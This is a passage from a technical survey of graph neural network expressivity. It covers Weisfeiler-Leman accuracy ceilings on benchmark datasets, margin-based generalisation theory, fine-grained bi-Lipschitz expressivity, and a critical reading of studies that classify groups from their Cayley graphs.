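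PPGT is a transformer close to the standard design for language and images. It encodes each pair of nodes by the probabilities that a random walk from one reaches the other after a given number of steps. These encodings are no more powerful than 3-WL, so PPGT can distinguish at most 50 regular pairs. Ma and colleagues also added sine and cosine functions of the probabilities, which contain no new information about the graph but make small differences easier to learn. This raised the number of CFI pairs distinguished from 8 to 24 and left the regular pairs at 50. Three other networks with encodings of this type also distinguished exactly 50 regular pairs.

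FloydNet is the clearest example of how much precomputed features can contribute. The version that works on pairs of nodes passes 50 pairs of regular graphs. When Yu and colleagues added the features that KP-GNN computes in advance, it passed 106, the same number as KP-GNN. It still passed 60 CFI pairs, compared with KP-GNN's 11, because of the network rather than the added features.

The gain from I²-GNN's encodings is harder to attribute. PPGT passes 120 regular pairs with these encodings, 20 more than I²-GNN's published score. But that score leaves out the 20 pairs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition, so I²-GNN might also have passed 120 if Wang and Zhang had tested it on them. Their theoretical total for I²-GNN is 20 pairs above its measured total. The transformer may therefore have added nothing on the regular pairs.

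Talhi and colleagues changed only the readout of a message-passing network. On the first 260 BREC pairs, it passed 48 of the 100 simple regular and strongly regular pairs, but only 8 of the 160 others. All node vectors are equal on a regular graph, so a readout that uses only these vectors would have passed none of those 100 pairs. The new readout must therefore use the graph's structure directly. The time and memory it needs depend on symmetry, and the pairs with the most automorphisms took up most of both.

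Vila-Miñana and colleagues separated all the strongly regular graphs in their study using counts of short cycles. These counts are precomputed too, and no neural network is involved.

The networks with the highest scores receive only the graph as input and work on units larger than pairs of nodes. FloydNet's versions for triples and quadruples separate exactly the pairs of graphs that the corresponding WL tests separate, and the version for quadruples misses only one pair, which is a CFI pair. BREC's regular graphs can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest architectures. These architectures are practical only for small graphs, since a 198-node graph has about 1.5 billion ordered quadruples of nodes, and the version for quadruples must store a vector for each.

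## Whether the limit matters on real datasets

The networks that pass almost all of BREC's pairs need so much time and memory that they are worth using only if plain message passing fails on data people care about. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. A network that cannot separate two graphs gives both the same answer.
2. Real tasks contain such pairs with different correct answers.
3. A network with more expressive power therefore makes more accurate predictions.

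The first step holds by definition. The other two concern data and training, so proofs about regular graphs and theorems about random graphs cannot settle them. In 2022 and 2023, researchers therefore ran 1-WL on the datasets common in graph neural network papers.

### How to compute an accuracy ceiling

To find out how accurate message passing could be on a dataset, one runs 1-WL on all its graphs for some number of rounds and groups the graphs with equal colour counts. A message-passing network with that many layers must give every graph in a group the same answer. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of graphs it gets right by giving each group's most common label. If a group contains two toxic molecules and one harmless one, for example, the network gets at most two of the three right.

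Grouping the graphs by isomorphism gives a second ceiling. It applies to any model that receives only the graph and uses no randomness, even one that solves the isomorphism problem. The limits of 1-WL can explain a shortfall only if the 1-WL ceiling is lower than this one.

Zopf computed 1-WL ceilings for eleven datasets. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, computed both ceilings for nine. Six of the nine each consist of many separate graphs, and the table gives the paper's results for those six, using three rounds of 1-WL.

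| Dataset | Graphs | Non-isomorphic graphs | Groups under 1-WL | Ceiling for any model | Ceiling for 1-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 537 | 537 | 88.60% | 88.60% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 387 | 387 | 63.27% | 63.27% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 100% | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 99.73% | 99.73% |
| PTC_MR | 344 | 328 | 328 | 99.13% | 99.13% |
| MUTAG | 188 | 175 | 171 | 100% | 100% |

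The two ceilings agree in every row. One round of 1-WL already separates all 1,069 non-isomorphic graphs in PROTEINS. In MUTAG, a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, one round sorts the 175 non-isomorphic graphs into only 90 groups, and three rounds sort them into 171. But molecules still grouped together after three rounds have the same label, so the ceiling is 100%. The other three datasets are citation networks in which the task is to classify nodes, and their ceilings are all at least 99.97%.

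Accuracy on IMDB-MULTI is limited because the dataset contains identical graphs with different labels. Each graph shows which actors appeared in films together, and the label is a film genre. Only 288 of the 1,500 graphs occur once. The other 1,212 are copies of 99 graphs, and copies often belong to different genres, so no rule that uses only the graph can classify more than 949 correctly. For instance, an actor who made a single film produces a complete graph on that film's cast, so two such films with casts of equal size give the same graph even if their genres differ.

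### A larger audit

Akbiyik, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *GRAPHTESTER*, computed 1-WL ceilings for 47 datasets and recorded how they change with the number of rounds and with node and edge features. With three rounds and all available features, 39 of the 43 classification datasets have a ceiling of at least 99%. The exceptions are COLLAB (98.4%), Fingerprint (92.6%) and the two IMDB sets. The paper does not compute isomorphism ceilings, so its figures alone do not show whether these shortfalls occur because 1-WL fails to distinguish different graphs or because identical graphs have different labels.

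For IMDB-MULTI they report 63.93% from the second round on, ten graphs more than the maximum that Subramonian and colleagues found for any model. The two figures cannot both be right, because isomorphic graphs always get the same colours, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Features often matter more than the number of rounds. On PTC_MR, three rounds give a ceiling of 89.8% without features and 99.4% with them. On Citeseer, a citation network, features raise the ceiling from 71.5% to 99.97%. BZR_MD is an extreme case because each molecule is a complete graph, with an edge between every two atoms. Without features, these graphs differ only in their number of atoms, so the ceiling is 65.0% for any number of rounds. Edge features raise it to 100%.

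### What a high ceiling leaves open

These ceilings measure whether a network could memorise a dataset. That is a weak requirement, because it is met if every graph differs from the others in some detail, even one unrelated to the label. Zopf also computed ceilings for zero rounds, which use the node labels but ignore edges. For DD, a dataset of proteins, this ceiling is already 100%. Akbiyik and colleagues report that the number of atoms alone gives a ceiling of 99.85% for AIDS, a dataset of molecules.

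A ceiling can greatly overstate how well message passing will do on new graphs. Suppose every graph in an artificial dataset has two separate pieces. The first piece is different in every graph and unrelated to the label. The second is a 6-cycle in one class and two triangles in the other. 1-WL separates all these graphs by their first pieces, so the ceiling is 100%. But message passing cannot distinguish the second pieces, so it would do no better than chance on new graphs. A network that detects triangles would classify every new graph correctly.

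In *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) prove that datasets with this problem exist. They built sets of 1,000 graphs with 16 to 128 nodes in which one round of 1-WL separates every non-isomorphic pair. A message-passing network scored between 47.9% and 49.0% on test graphs, no better than guessing. When they marked the nodes that lie in a suitable small pattern, the same kind of network scored 100%. More expressive power can therefore raise accuracy even when 1-WL already allows 100% accuracy.

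The same may happen with real molecules. In ZINC, a common dataset, the target is a solubility score that includes a penalty for rings of more than six atoms. With atom types as features, one round of 1-WL separates the molecules well enough for a model to memorise every score. But to score new molecules, a model has to recognise large rings, which message passing cannot do in general. Message-passing models can still learn approximate signs of large rings, such as particular arrangements of atoms, but the ceiling does not measure how well these work.

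Subramonian and colleagues chose their datasets because influential papers had used them to support claims about expressive power, and they conclude that these datasets are poor tests of harder tasks such as counting triangles. The audits are therefore evidence against those claims, but much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on cycles.

### Molecules that message passing confuses

Message passing cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl using only their atoms and bonds. Both are real compounds, so the limit can matter in chemistry. Giving each atom a feature for the size of the rings that contain it separates the two with little extra computation, because decalin has six-membered rings and bicyclopentyl has five-membered ones.

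Such pairs seem to be rare in the datasets researchers use. MUTAG consists largely of compounds built from carbon rings, which have similar local structure, and 1-WL does confuse a few of them. NCI1 has 4,110 molecules with more varied atoms, and Zopf found that three rounds of 1-WL identify every molecule that has no identical copy. The highest possible accuracy is 99.83%, which leaves seven errors, all involving molecules with copies. NCI1 does not record whether a bond is single or double, so some of these copies may be different compounds that look the same in the data.

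A larger dataset gives 1-WL more chances to fail, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of graphs. MUTAG has 17,578 pairs of molecules, while ogbg-molhiv has about 41,000 molecules and more than 800 million pairs. Yet with node features, the ceiling for ogbg-molhiv after two rounds is 100.00% to two decimal places. One class is so common that the number of atoms alone gives a ceiling of 96.5%, which makes this result less impressive.

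Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024), in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, recommend measuring expressive power on the kinds of graphs that occur in an application. Most molecules, for example, are planar, meaning they can be drawn without crossing edges. Specialized algorithms solve the isomorphism problem more efficiently for planar graphs than for graphs in general. A planar graph with n ≥ 3 nodes has at most 3n − 6 edges, which is 42 for 16 nodes. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph each have 16 nodes and 48 edges, so neither is planar. A network can fail to distinguish these two graphs and still distinguish all the molecules it is given in practice.

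### Accuracy far below the ceiling

Trained models do not come close to their ceilings, so expressive power is not the main obstacle. Franks and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the 1-WL colour counts of five datasets, without node or edge labels. They then repeated this with extra initial colours that mark which nodes lie in small patterns, using eight sets of cycles or complete graphs with three to six nodes. The table compares their results with the ceilings that Akbiyik and colleagues computed for three rounds without features.

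| Dataset | Ceiling | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with marked patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 100.0% | 90.4% | 34.1% | 36.6–40.6% |
| MUTAG | 96.8% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 82.7–84.7% |
| PROTEINS | 97.5% | 79.9% | 68.1% | 63.6–65.3% |
| PTC_FM | 89.4% | 70.1% | 55.7% | 56.0–57.2% |
| PTC_MR | 89.8% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 54.3–56.5% |

On ENZYMES, which has six classes, test accuracy is 66 points below the ceiling, and the marked patterns recover at most 6.5 of those points. The patterns make little difference on MUTAG and the two PTC datasets, and every set of patterns lowers accuracy on PROTEINS.

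Zopf found that some single-layer networks cannot fit even their training data. On IMDB-BINARY, a small neural network given the 1-WL colour counts reached the ceiling of 88.6%, but GIN reached only 73.7% and a GCN 66.0%. On a Reddit dataset with five classes, none of the models exceeded 60%, although the ceiling is 100%. One of Zopf's figures must be an error or come from a different setting, because Zopf reports that GIN fitted MUTAG perfectly with one layer but gives a ceiling of 95.7% for one round.

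The power to separate graphs is also a poor guide to choosing node features. Akbiyik and colleagues compared two positional encodings on ZINC and found that eigenvectors identified the molecules better than random-walk probabilities. But an earlier study had found that a trained network predicts better with the random-walk probabilities. Akbiyik and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the smallest encoding that identifies the graphs well enough, rather than the one with the most power to separate them.

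In a second experiment, they gave simple node features to GraphGPS, a graph transformer, in place of its usual encodings. One feature was closeness centrality, which is based on a node's average distance to the others. It does not separate any of the 17,465 pairs of strongly regular graphs in their own test set. Yet on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images converted to graphs, closeness centrality gave an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 72.3% for the best published encoding. On another task, PATTERN, it did slightly worse, at 86.0% compared with 86.7%. These small differences are not evidence that failing on strongly regular graphs matters for these tasks.

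### When extra power helps a model generalise

Learning theory separates two sources of error, and the ceilings concern only one of them. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, review a bound of the form

error on new graphs ≤ lowest error the architecture can reach + estimation error

The estimation error comes from training on a limited number of examples. For a network with L layers and d numbers per node, trained on m graphs with degrees of at most b, this error is on the order of d · L · b / √m. Extra expressive power can lower the first term, but a more complex architecture usually raises the second.

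The bound is too loose to predict actual errors. For three layers, 64 numbers per node, degrees up to 4 and 169 training graphs, the expression equals 768/13, or about 59, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ayday and colleagues say such bounds are loose because they ignore how training selects a network.

Franks and colleagues set out to correct an earlier line of theory, which implied that more expressive networks always generalise worse when the amount of data stays the same. That theory used the VC dimension, the largest number of graphs that a class of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. For message-passing networks, this number grows with the number of graphs that 1-WL separates. In experiments, however, more expressive networks often generalise better.

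Franks and colleagues use the margin to explain the discrepancy. They represent each graph by its vector of colour counts and suppose that a flat boundary separates the two classes. The margin λ is half the gap between the classes. If all vectors lie in a ball of radius r, the VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is on the order of r²/λ², however many colours there are. More expressive power therefore helps if it widens the gap between classes relative to the spread of the data.

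The 6-cycle and the two triangles are the simplest case. Without marks, their colour counts are equal, so their vectors are at distance 0 and no boundary separates them. If we mark all nodes that lie in a triangle, the two graphs share no colours. Their vectors are then √2 apart when scaled to length 1, which is the largest possible distance between such vectors without negative entries.

Marks can also bring two graphs closer together. If a colour occurs four times in one graph and never in the other, it contributes 4² = 16 to the squared distance between the graphs' vectors. If the marks split these four nodes into two colours of two nodes each, the contribution falls to 2² + 2² = 8. Franks and colleagues prove that such losses in distance can outweigh the gains, even when the vectors have length 1.

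A different measure of similarity avoids this problem. For each colour in each round, it takes the smaller of the two graphs' counts, then adds these up. In the example, this overlap is 0 before and after the split. Splitting colours can never increase the overlap, so extra marks never bring two graphs closer. But the marks may also push apart graphs of the same class. Franks and colleagues prove that the margin grows if the squared distance increases more for every pair from different classes than for any pair from the same class. This condition depends on the class labels, so expressive power alone cannot guarantee an improvement.

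Another test of the theory used random 20-node graphs, each labeled with the number of copies of a small pattern it contained. The table shows results for cycles of length four. The marked version has information about which nodes lie in such a cycle, but not about how many cycles there are.

| Edge probability | Test accuracy, 1-WL | Test accuracy, marked | Margin, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 99.9% | 0.037 |
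| 0.1 | 46.8% | 98.2% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 78.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 0.002 |

The marked version fitted the training data perfectly in all four rows, and its test accuracy fell as the margin shrank. But denser graphs also have a wider range of cycle counts, so there are more classes and fewer examples of each, which alone would make the task harder. The last two rows have the same margin to three decimal places but very different accuracies, so the margin does not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

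On PROTEINS, adding the marks had the effect the theory predicts when more expressive power only adds capacity. The margin fell from 0.090 to between 0.047 and 0.078, training accuracy rose from 79.9% to between 87% and 92%, and test accuracy dropped. On ENZYMES, the margin also shrank slightly, but test accuracy rose. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the gap between training and test accuracy. With the best set of patterns, both accuracies rose and the gap stayed at about 56 points.

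Results for linear classifiers may not carry over to neural networks. When Franks and colleagues added the same marks to GIN, accuracy rose on all five datasets, including PROTEINS. On ENZYMES it rose by at least 7% for every set of patterns. Their networks averaged the node vectors in the readout, which discards information that a sum would keep, so the marks may have compensated for a weak design. In the position paper, Morris and colleagues say it is not fully clear why more expressive networks often generalise better, and they call for precise conditions.

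### Similar graphs and similar outputs

A test for separation has only two results, equal or different. To generalise from examples, a network also needs to give similar outputs for similar graphs. Morris and colleagues criticise the usual definition of expressive power for ignoring this. They point out that several designs separate exactly the same pairs of graphs as 1-WL but perform differently in practice, and that the best design depends on the task.

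Colour refinement (1-WL) can even separate two similar graphs while failing to separate two less similar ones. Removing one edge from a 6-cycle leaves a path, which 1-WL separates from the cycle in one round. Turning the 6-cycle into two triangles takes four changes (two edges removed and two added), but 1-WL gives these two graphs the same colours. Subramonian and colleagues use similar examples to argue that 1-WL is the wrong standard for a task such as predicting how many changes turn one graph into another.

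They also surveyed 18 people who work on machine learning with graphs. Thirteen defined expressive power, in their own words, as the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart. But when asked whether it includes giving similar graphs proportionately similar representations, ten said yes and eight said no. The sample is too small to tell which view is more common, but the split shows that experts use the term in different senses. On a scale from 1 to 6, the participants gave generalisation an average priority of 5.0 and expressive power 4.2.

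Training can capture useful similarities between graphs that 1-WL's colours miss. Subramonian and colleagues trained GIN on their six datasets of graphs, then measured how similar each pair of graphs was, once using GIN's vectors and once using 1-WL's colour counts. On almost all the datasets, the similarity of GIN's vectors was a better sign that two graphs had the same label. This is unsurprising, because GIN was trained on the labels and 1-WL does not use them. The comparison still shows that a good classifier does not have to preserve every distinction that 1-WL makes.

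Preserving too many distinctions can also threaten privacy when the nodes are people. In a credit network with 30,000 nodes, three rounds of 1-WL gave 97.9% of the nodes a unique colour. Subramonian and colleagues warn that a graph neural network that reproduces these colours could reveal who someone is.

Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, replaces the yes-or-no question with a condition on distances. Let F(G) be the network's output vector for a graph G, and let ρ(G, H) measure how different two graphs are. The network is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that

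c · ρ(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · ρ(G, H)

for all graphs G and H under consideration. The upper bound ensures that similar graphs get similar outputs, and the lower bound that different graphs do not end up almost on top of each other.

One of Sverdlov's choices for ρ is based on fractional isomorphism. For two unlabelled graphs of equal size with adjacency matrices A and B, this ρ measures how close DA − BD can get to zero when D is a doubly stochastic matrix, so it is zero exactly when 1-WL cannot distinguish the graphs.

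Networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours violate the lower bound. In Amir and colleagues' example, neighbours with the values a − ε and a + ε give a sum only about ε² away from that of two neighbours with the value a. Sverdlov's network, FSW-GNN, projects the neighbours' vectors onto several lines, sorts the values on each line and computes features from the sorted lists. In the example, the sorted lists differ by ε in both positions, so the difference does not shrink to ε². Sverdlov proves that a sufficiently wide FSW-GNN with as many layers as the largest graph has nodes is bi-Lipschitz for almost all parameters if the node features are bounded. The definition requires only that c is positive, so the outputs for two different graphs could still be very close.

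In one experiment, each graph was a cycle with a source node and a target node r steps apart. The target had one of five labels, which the network had to output at the source. A cycle is regular, but the features of the source and target break its symmetry, so a GIN with enough layers could in principle solve the task. In practice, GIN and the other standard networks failed as r grew. FSW-GNN scored 100% at all distances up to 15, on cycles and on two other kinds of graph, but its accuracy fell beyond about 20.

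FSW-GNN has no more power to separate graphs than 1-WL, so it cannot separate any of BREC's 400 pairs. Tests on such graphs therefore cannot detect the improvement that Sverdlov measured.

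## Reading a result: two studies of networks on Cayley graphs

Regular graphs are rare in most datasets, but two research projects in 2026 trained networks only on regular graphs. Both projects turned groups, the algebraic objects that describe symmetry, into regular graphs called Cayley graphs, and tested whether a network could recognise properties of the group from the graph. The networks often scored highly, which seems to conflict with the limit on message passing. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the networks received besides the edges.

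### From a group to a regular graph

A group is a set of elements with an associative multiplication, an identity element e and an inverse for every element. The order of a group is the number of elements in it. For example, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form the group S₃, which consists of e, two rotations r and r², and three reflections. A set of elements generates the group if every element of the group is a product of elements from the set and their inverses.

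A Cayley graph of a group has one node for each element, and an edge from g to gs for every element g and every chosen generator s. Suppose we generate S₃ with the rotation r and one reflection s. Multiplication by r connects e, r and r² in a triangle and the three reflections in another. Multiplication by s joins each node of one triangle to a different node of the other. If we ignore the directions of the edges, the result is the triangular prism.

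The graph depends on the generators as well as the group. With the three reflections as generators, S₃ gives K3,3 instead. Different groups can also share a graph. The cyclic group C₆, the rotations of a regular hexagon, gives the same prism if we generate it by a half turn and a third of a turn. C₆ is abelian, meaning that ab = ba for all elements a and b, and S₃ is not. The undirected graph therefore doesn't always determine whether a group is abelian.

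Every Cayley graph is regular because each node has one outgoing and one incoming edge per generator. It is also vertex-transitive. Left multiplication by a fixed element a maps the edge from g to gs to the edge from ag to ags, so it is an automorphism. For any two nodes g and h, setting a = hg⁻¹ gives an automorphism that maps g to h.

### What constant features leave to learn

If all nodes of a Cayley graph start with the same features, their vectors stay equal, as on any regular graph, so the output can depend on very little of the graph's structure.

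| Aggregation and readout | What the output can depend on |
|---|---|
| Sum, then sum | order of the group and degree |
| Sum, then mean | degree |
| GCN, then mean | nothing |

With directed edges, the degree is the number of generators, g. With undirected edges, it is usually 2g − g₂, where g₂ is the number of generators that are their own inverses (Barket, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the Graphical Nature of Symmetries*). For S₃ with generators r and s, this gives 2 · 2 − 1 = 3.

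Labelling each edge with its generator would not help. The labelled graph contains the group's entire multiplication table, but every node still receives exactly one message per label, so all nodes keep the same colour. If one node is also marked, colour refinement gives every node its own colour and identifies the labelled graph. If two nodes u and v had the same final colour, following the same labels backwards from both would lead to nodes that also share a colour. But a path that leads from u to the marked node leads from v to a different node, which cannot have the marked node's colour.

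### A perfect score on solvability

In *Graph Neural Networks for Predicting Solvability of Finite Groups*, Weissblat (2026) trained networks to recognise solvable groups. The commutator of two elements a and b is aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which equals e exactly when they commute. All the commutators of a group generate a subgroup, the commutators of that subgroup generate another, and so on. The group is solvable if this series ends with e alone. In S₃, the first step leaves the three rotations (counting e), and the second leaves only e. In A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, the commutators generate all 60 elements again, so the series never shrinks and A₅ is not solvable.

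The benchmark has 200 groups, of which 120 are solvable. It uses 96 groups for training, 58 for validation and 46 for testing. Weissblat compared 20 sizes of a two-layer GCN with a mean readout and chose the one that did best on the validation groups. The chosen network had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on solvable and non-solvable groups, of 1.000 on the test groups. Eight runs with different random seeds and learning rates scored between 0.956 and 1.000.

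Each node has two features, its degree and its distance from the identity element. The degree is the same at every node, but only the identity has distance 0, so the second feature marks that node. The bound for unmarked regular graphs therefore does not apply. For example, the six distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 in both the prism and K3,3. A GCN layer averages each node's value with those of its three neighbours. The sums before division by 4 are 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 in the prism, but 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 in K3,3. A nonlinear function applied before the mean readout can then separate the graphs.

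A Cayley graph is vertex-transitive, so the marked graphs are isomorphic whichever node is marked. One marked copy is therefore as informative as the separate copies for all nodes that other architectures need. Marking a single node still does not let the network separate graphs that 3-WL cannot.

The mark also reveals the order n of the group, because the share of nodes at distance 0 is 1/n. Even a mean readout can therefore preserve n in principle.

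### Solvable, or only small?

The smallest non-solvable group, A₅, has order 60, so a rule that calls a group solvable if its order is below 60 never calls a non-solvable group solvable. Applying this rule to Weissblat's test groups requires their orders. The dihedral group Dₙ, the symmetries of a regular polygon with n sides, has order 2n. Under the other convention the subscript is the order, but the benchmark includes D₃ and D₇, and dihedral groups have even order. The quaternion group Qₘ has order m.

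Of the 24 solvable test groups, 19 have an order below 60. The rule misclassifies the other five, which are C₄×Q₁₆, D₂×Q₁₆ and C₄×D₈, with order 64, D₃×Q₃₂, with order 192, and D₄×Q₆₄, with order 512. Its balanced accuracy is (19/24 + 22/22)/2 = 0.896. With a cutoff between 64 and 168, chosen by looking at the test groups, it reaches 0.936. The network did better than this in every run, so it used more than a single cutoff on size. But a size cutoff can achieve most of the network's score without any information about solvability.

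The two least confident predictions suggest different explanations. The network gave D₄×Q₆₄ a probability of 0.508 of being solvable. D₄×Q₆₄ is by far the largest solvable test group, so a low score is what one would expect if the network relied on size. The network gave C₂×S₄ a probability of 0.557, even though that group has only 48 elements and the four solvable groups of order 64 to 192 all scored at least 0.978. C₂×S₄ is the only solvable test group whose commutator series takes three steps to reach e, so the network may have detected something related to solvability. It may also have associated symmetric groups with the non-solvable class, since S₅ to S₉ and their products are all non-solvable.

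Weissblat's follow-up, *A General Framework for Learning Algebraic Properties from Cayley Graphs* (2026), makes the shortcut more plausible. It uses a different collection of 176 groups, and the size rule outperforms the network on its test groups.

| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable and non-solvable test groups | 24 and 22 | 28 and 12 |
| Solvable test groups of order below 60 | 19 | 26 |
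| Balanced accuracy of the size rule | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| Balanced accuracy of the network | 1.000 | 0.875 |

The network misclassified three non-solvable groups, of order 60, 168 and 240, as solvable. Two of them belong to the family PSL(2, q), built from 2×2 matrices, which Weissblat kept out of training. All seven test groups in this family are simple, meaning that their only normal subgroups are {e} and the whole group. They are equally far from being solvable, since the commutators of each generate the whole group, but the network's scores fall steadily as the groups get larger. The same happens with a second network trained to recognise nilpotent groups, a narrower class than solvable ones.

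| q | Order | Probability of "solvable" | Probability of "nilpotent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.987 | 0.358 |
| 7 | 168 | 0.843 | 0.191 |
| 11 | 660 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| 13 | 1,092 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| 17 | 2,448 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 19 | 3,420 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 23 | 6,072 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

This pattern does not prove that the networks measured size. S₅, of order 120, counted as non-solvable with a solvability score of 0.409, while the larger PSL(2,7) did not. Average distance from the identity, or how quickly the number of nodes grows with distance, could produce a similar trend.

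### How new was the unseen family?

Weissblat takes the first study's success on PSL(2, q) as evidence that the network generalises to an unseen family. But PSL(2, 5) is isomorphic to A₅, which was in the training or validation data. The benchmark also contains 13 groups SL(2, q), only two of them in the test set. Treating each matrix in SL(2, q) as equal to its negative gives PSL(2, q), so the network had trained on groups closely related to the new family.

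The follow-up leaves out SL(2, q), and its network scored 0.987 on PSL(2,5), compared with 0.007 for the first network. Leaving out these groups may explain the difference, but the follow-up also has only 35 non-solvable groups instead of 80.

### Two equal graphs with different scores

The follow-up also reports a balanced accuracy of 1.000 for recognising abelian groups, which is hard to reconcile with Weissblat's description of the graphs. The test groups include the non-abelian D₁₀ and the abelian C₂×C₁₀. The generators of D₁₀ are a rotation, which produces two 10-cycles, and a reflection, which joins each node of one cycle to a node of the other. C₂×C₁₀ has one generator from each factor, which again gives two 10-cycles joined node to node. The two graphs are therefore the same prism, with the same degrees and distances from the identity.

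Any network that ignores node numbering must give the two groups equal scores and misclassify one of them. The published scores for "abelian" are 0.010 for D₁₀ and 0.996 for C₂×C₁₀, so the graphs or features must have differed from the description. The perfect score is not evidence about abelian groups until someone finds out how they differed.

### A census of 131,406 graphs

Barket and colleagues built a much larger dataset, with one Cayley graph for every group of order up to 767 except those of order 512. They took the groups and generators from GAP, a computer algebra system, and labeled each graph with seven properties of its group. The stored edges are directed and marked with their generators, but the formulas for the graph networks do not use the generator marks.

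The node inputs are either all ones or the first few eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, and Barket and colleagues do not say which they used for each result. They chose a mean readout so that the networks would not rely on the order of the group. The table gives precision, the share of groups the network labels positive that are positive, and recall, the share of positive groups that the network finds. It leaves out groups of order 256, which they treat separately.

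| Property | Meaning | Share of groups | GCN: precision, recall | GIN: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abelian | all elements commute | 2.0% | 0.019, 1.000 | 0.877, 0.934 |
| Nilpotent | repeated commutators with the whole group end at e | 16.0% | 0.161, 1.000 | 0.986, 0.995 |
| Simple | no normal subgroups except {e} and itself | 0.2% | 0, 0 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Perfect | commutators generate the whole group | 0.0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
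| Solvable | commutator series ends at e | 99.9% | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.999, 1.000 |
| Monolithic | exactly one minimal normal subgroup | 1.5% | 0.015, 1.000 | 0.446, 0.330 |
| Cyclic | one element generates the group | 1.0% | 0.010, 1.000 | 0.664, 0.529 |

The GCN column looks like the output of a network that cannot separate any two graphs. For each property, the GCN either accepts every group or rejects every group. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive group above a random negative one, with ties counting half, is 0.500 for all seven properties, as expected from theory when the inputs are constant. Constant inputs leave no differences between nodes to smooth away, so the smoothing that Barket and colleagues suggest cannot explain the result. The GCN's high accuracy on simple, perfect and solvable groups reflects only how rare one of the two classes is, so it does not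 support their conclusion that the GCN detects coarse structure.

GIN with constant inputs and a mean readout could still use the degree, and GAP's choice of generators makes the degree surprisingly informative. For a solvable group, it lists one generator for each prime factor of the order, counting repeated factors. GAP's *The Small Groups Library* shows the cyclic group of order 60 = 2 · 2 · 3 · 5 with four generators, for example, and A₅ with only two. This has consequences for several of GIN's results:

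- **Simple groups.** A group in the census has exactly one generator if and only if its order is prime, and all such groups are simple. There are 135 of them, and only five other simple groups up to order 767. The number of generators alone therefore identifies 96% of the simple groups without a false positive.
- **Solvable groups.** GIN's precision and recall are the same as the GCN's. Its ROC AUC of 0.992 does show that it ranks groups usefully, but the small number of generators of groups such as A₅ could be enough for that.
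- **Cyclic groups.** The rule "at most two generators" finds 48% of the cyclic groups, with a precision of at most 75%. GIN finds 53% with a precision of 66%, which is no clear improvement.

The result on nilpotent groups is different. Orders 384 and 640 both have eight prime factors, counting repeats, and all groups of these orders are solvable, so all 41,710 graphs have eight generators. Only 4,656 of these groups are nilpotent, but they make up a large share of the roughly 12,000 nilpotent groups outside order 256. With directed edges and constant inputs, GIN would have to give all 41,710 graphs the same label. If the test groups have the same mix as the census, labeling them all nilpotent would limit its precision to about 25%, and labeling them all non-nilpotent would limit its recall to about 61%. Its precision was 98.6% and its recall was 99.5%, so it must have had other information.

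The same reasoning applies to abelian groups. GAP lists 231 groups of order 96, all with six generators, and only seven are abelian. The number of generators therefore cannot explain how GIN finds 93% of the abelian groups with 88% precision.

### What eigenvectors add

Laplacian eigenvectors are the most likely source of the extra information. On a regular graph of degree d, an eigenvector's entries at a node's neighbours sum to d − λ times its entry at that node, where λ is the eigenvalue. A single layer can therefore recover information about the eigenvalues. Eigenvectors also reveal the group's order, n, if they have length 1, as software usually returns them. The squares of the n entries then average 1/n, and a mean readout preserves this average.

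Eigenvectors also depend on more than the graph. On a vertex-transitive graph, any node feature that depends only on the graph's structure has the same value at every node. Eigenvector entries can differ between nodes only because the software picks one basis, or one sign, from equally valid options. That choice can depend on how GAP numbers the elements, so a network might learn patterns in the numbering. Barket and colleagues write that the resulting node vectors depend only on the graph structure, which is true of constant inputs but not of eigenvectors.

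Undirected edges are another possible source, because the degree would then reveal how many generators are their own inverses, a number that differs between groups of the same order.

### Holding size and degree fixed

The experiment on groups of order 256 removes most shortcuts. The task is to find the 1,130 monolithic groups. The dataset page *cayley graphs 256* (Grimaldi, 2025) lists 56,092 graphs, each with 2,048 directed edges, or eight per node, so neither the order of a group nor its number of generators helps to identify the monolithic ones.

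GIN reached a ROC AUC of 0.959, so it must have used eigenvectors or undirected edges. However, it found only 27% of the monolithic groups, and XGBoost, a decision-tree method given precomputed graph statistics, had the same ROC AUC. The GCN's published precision of 0.853 and recall of 0.863 are inconsistent with its published accuracy of 0.979. With 2% of the groups monolithic, that precision and recall would give an accuracy of 0.994, while labelling every group non-monolithic would give 0.980.

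Even at a fixed order, a network may learn about the generators rather than the group. In this part of the census, the diameter along directed edges is 8 for all 22 abelian groups and at most 7 for all others, so the diameter alone is enough to identify the abelian groups. But the diameter depends on the choice of generators. With one generator, the cyclic group of order 256 has a graph that is a single directed cycle with diameter 255, and Barket and colleagues describe a non-abelian group of the same order that has diameter 33 with different generators.

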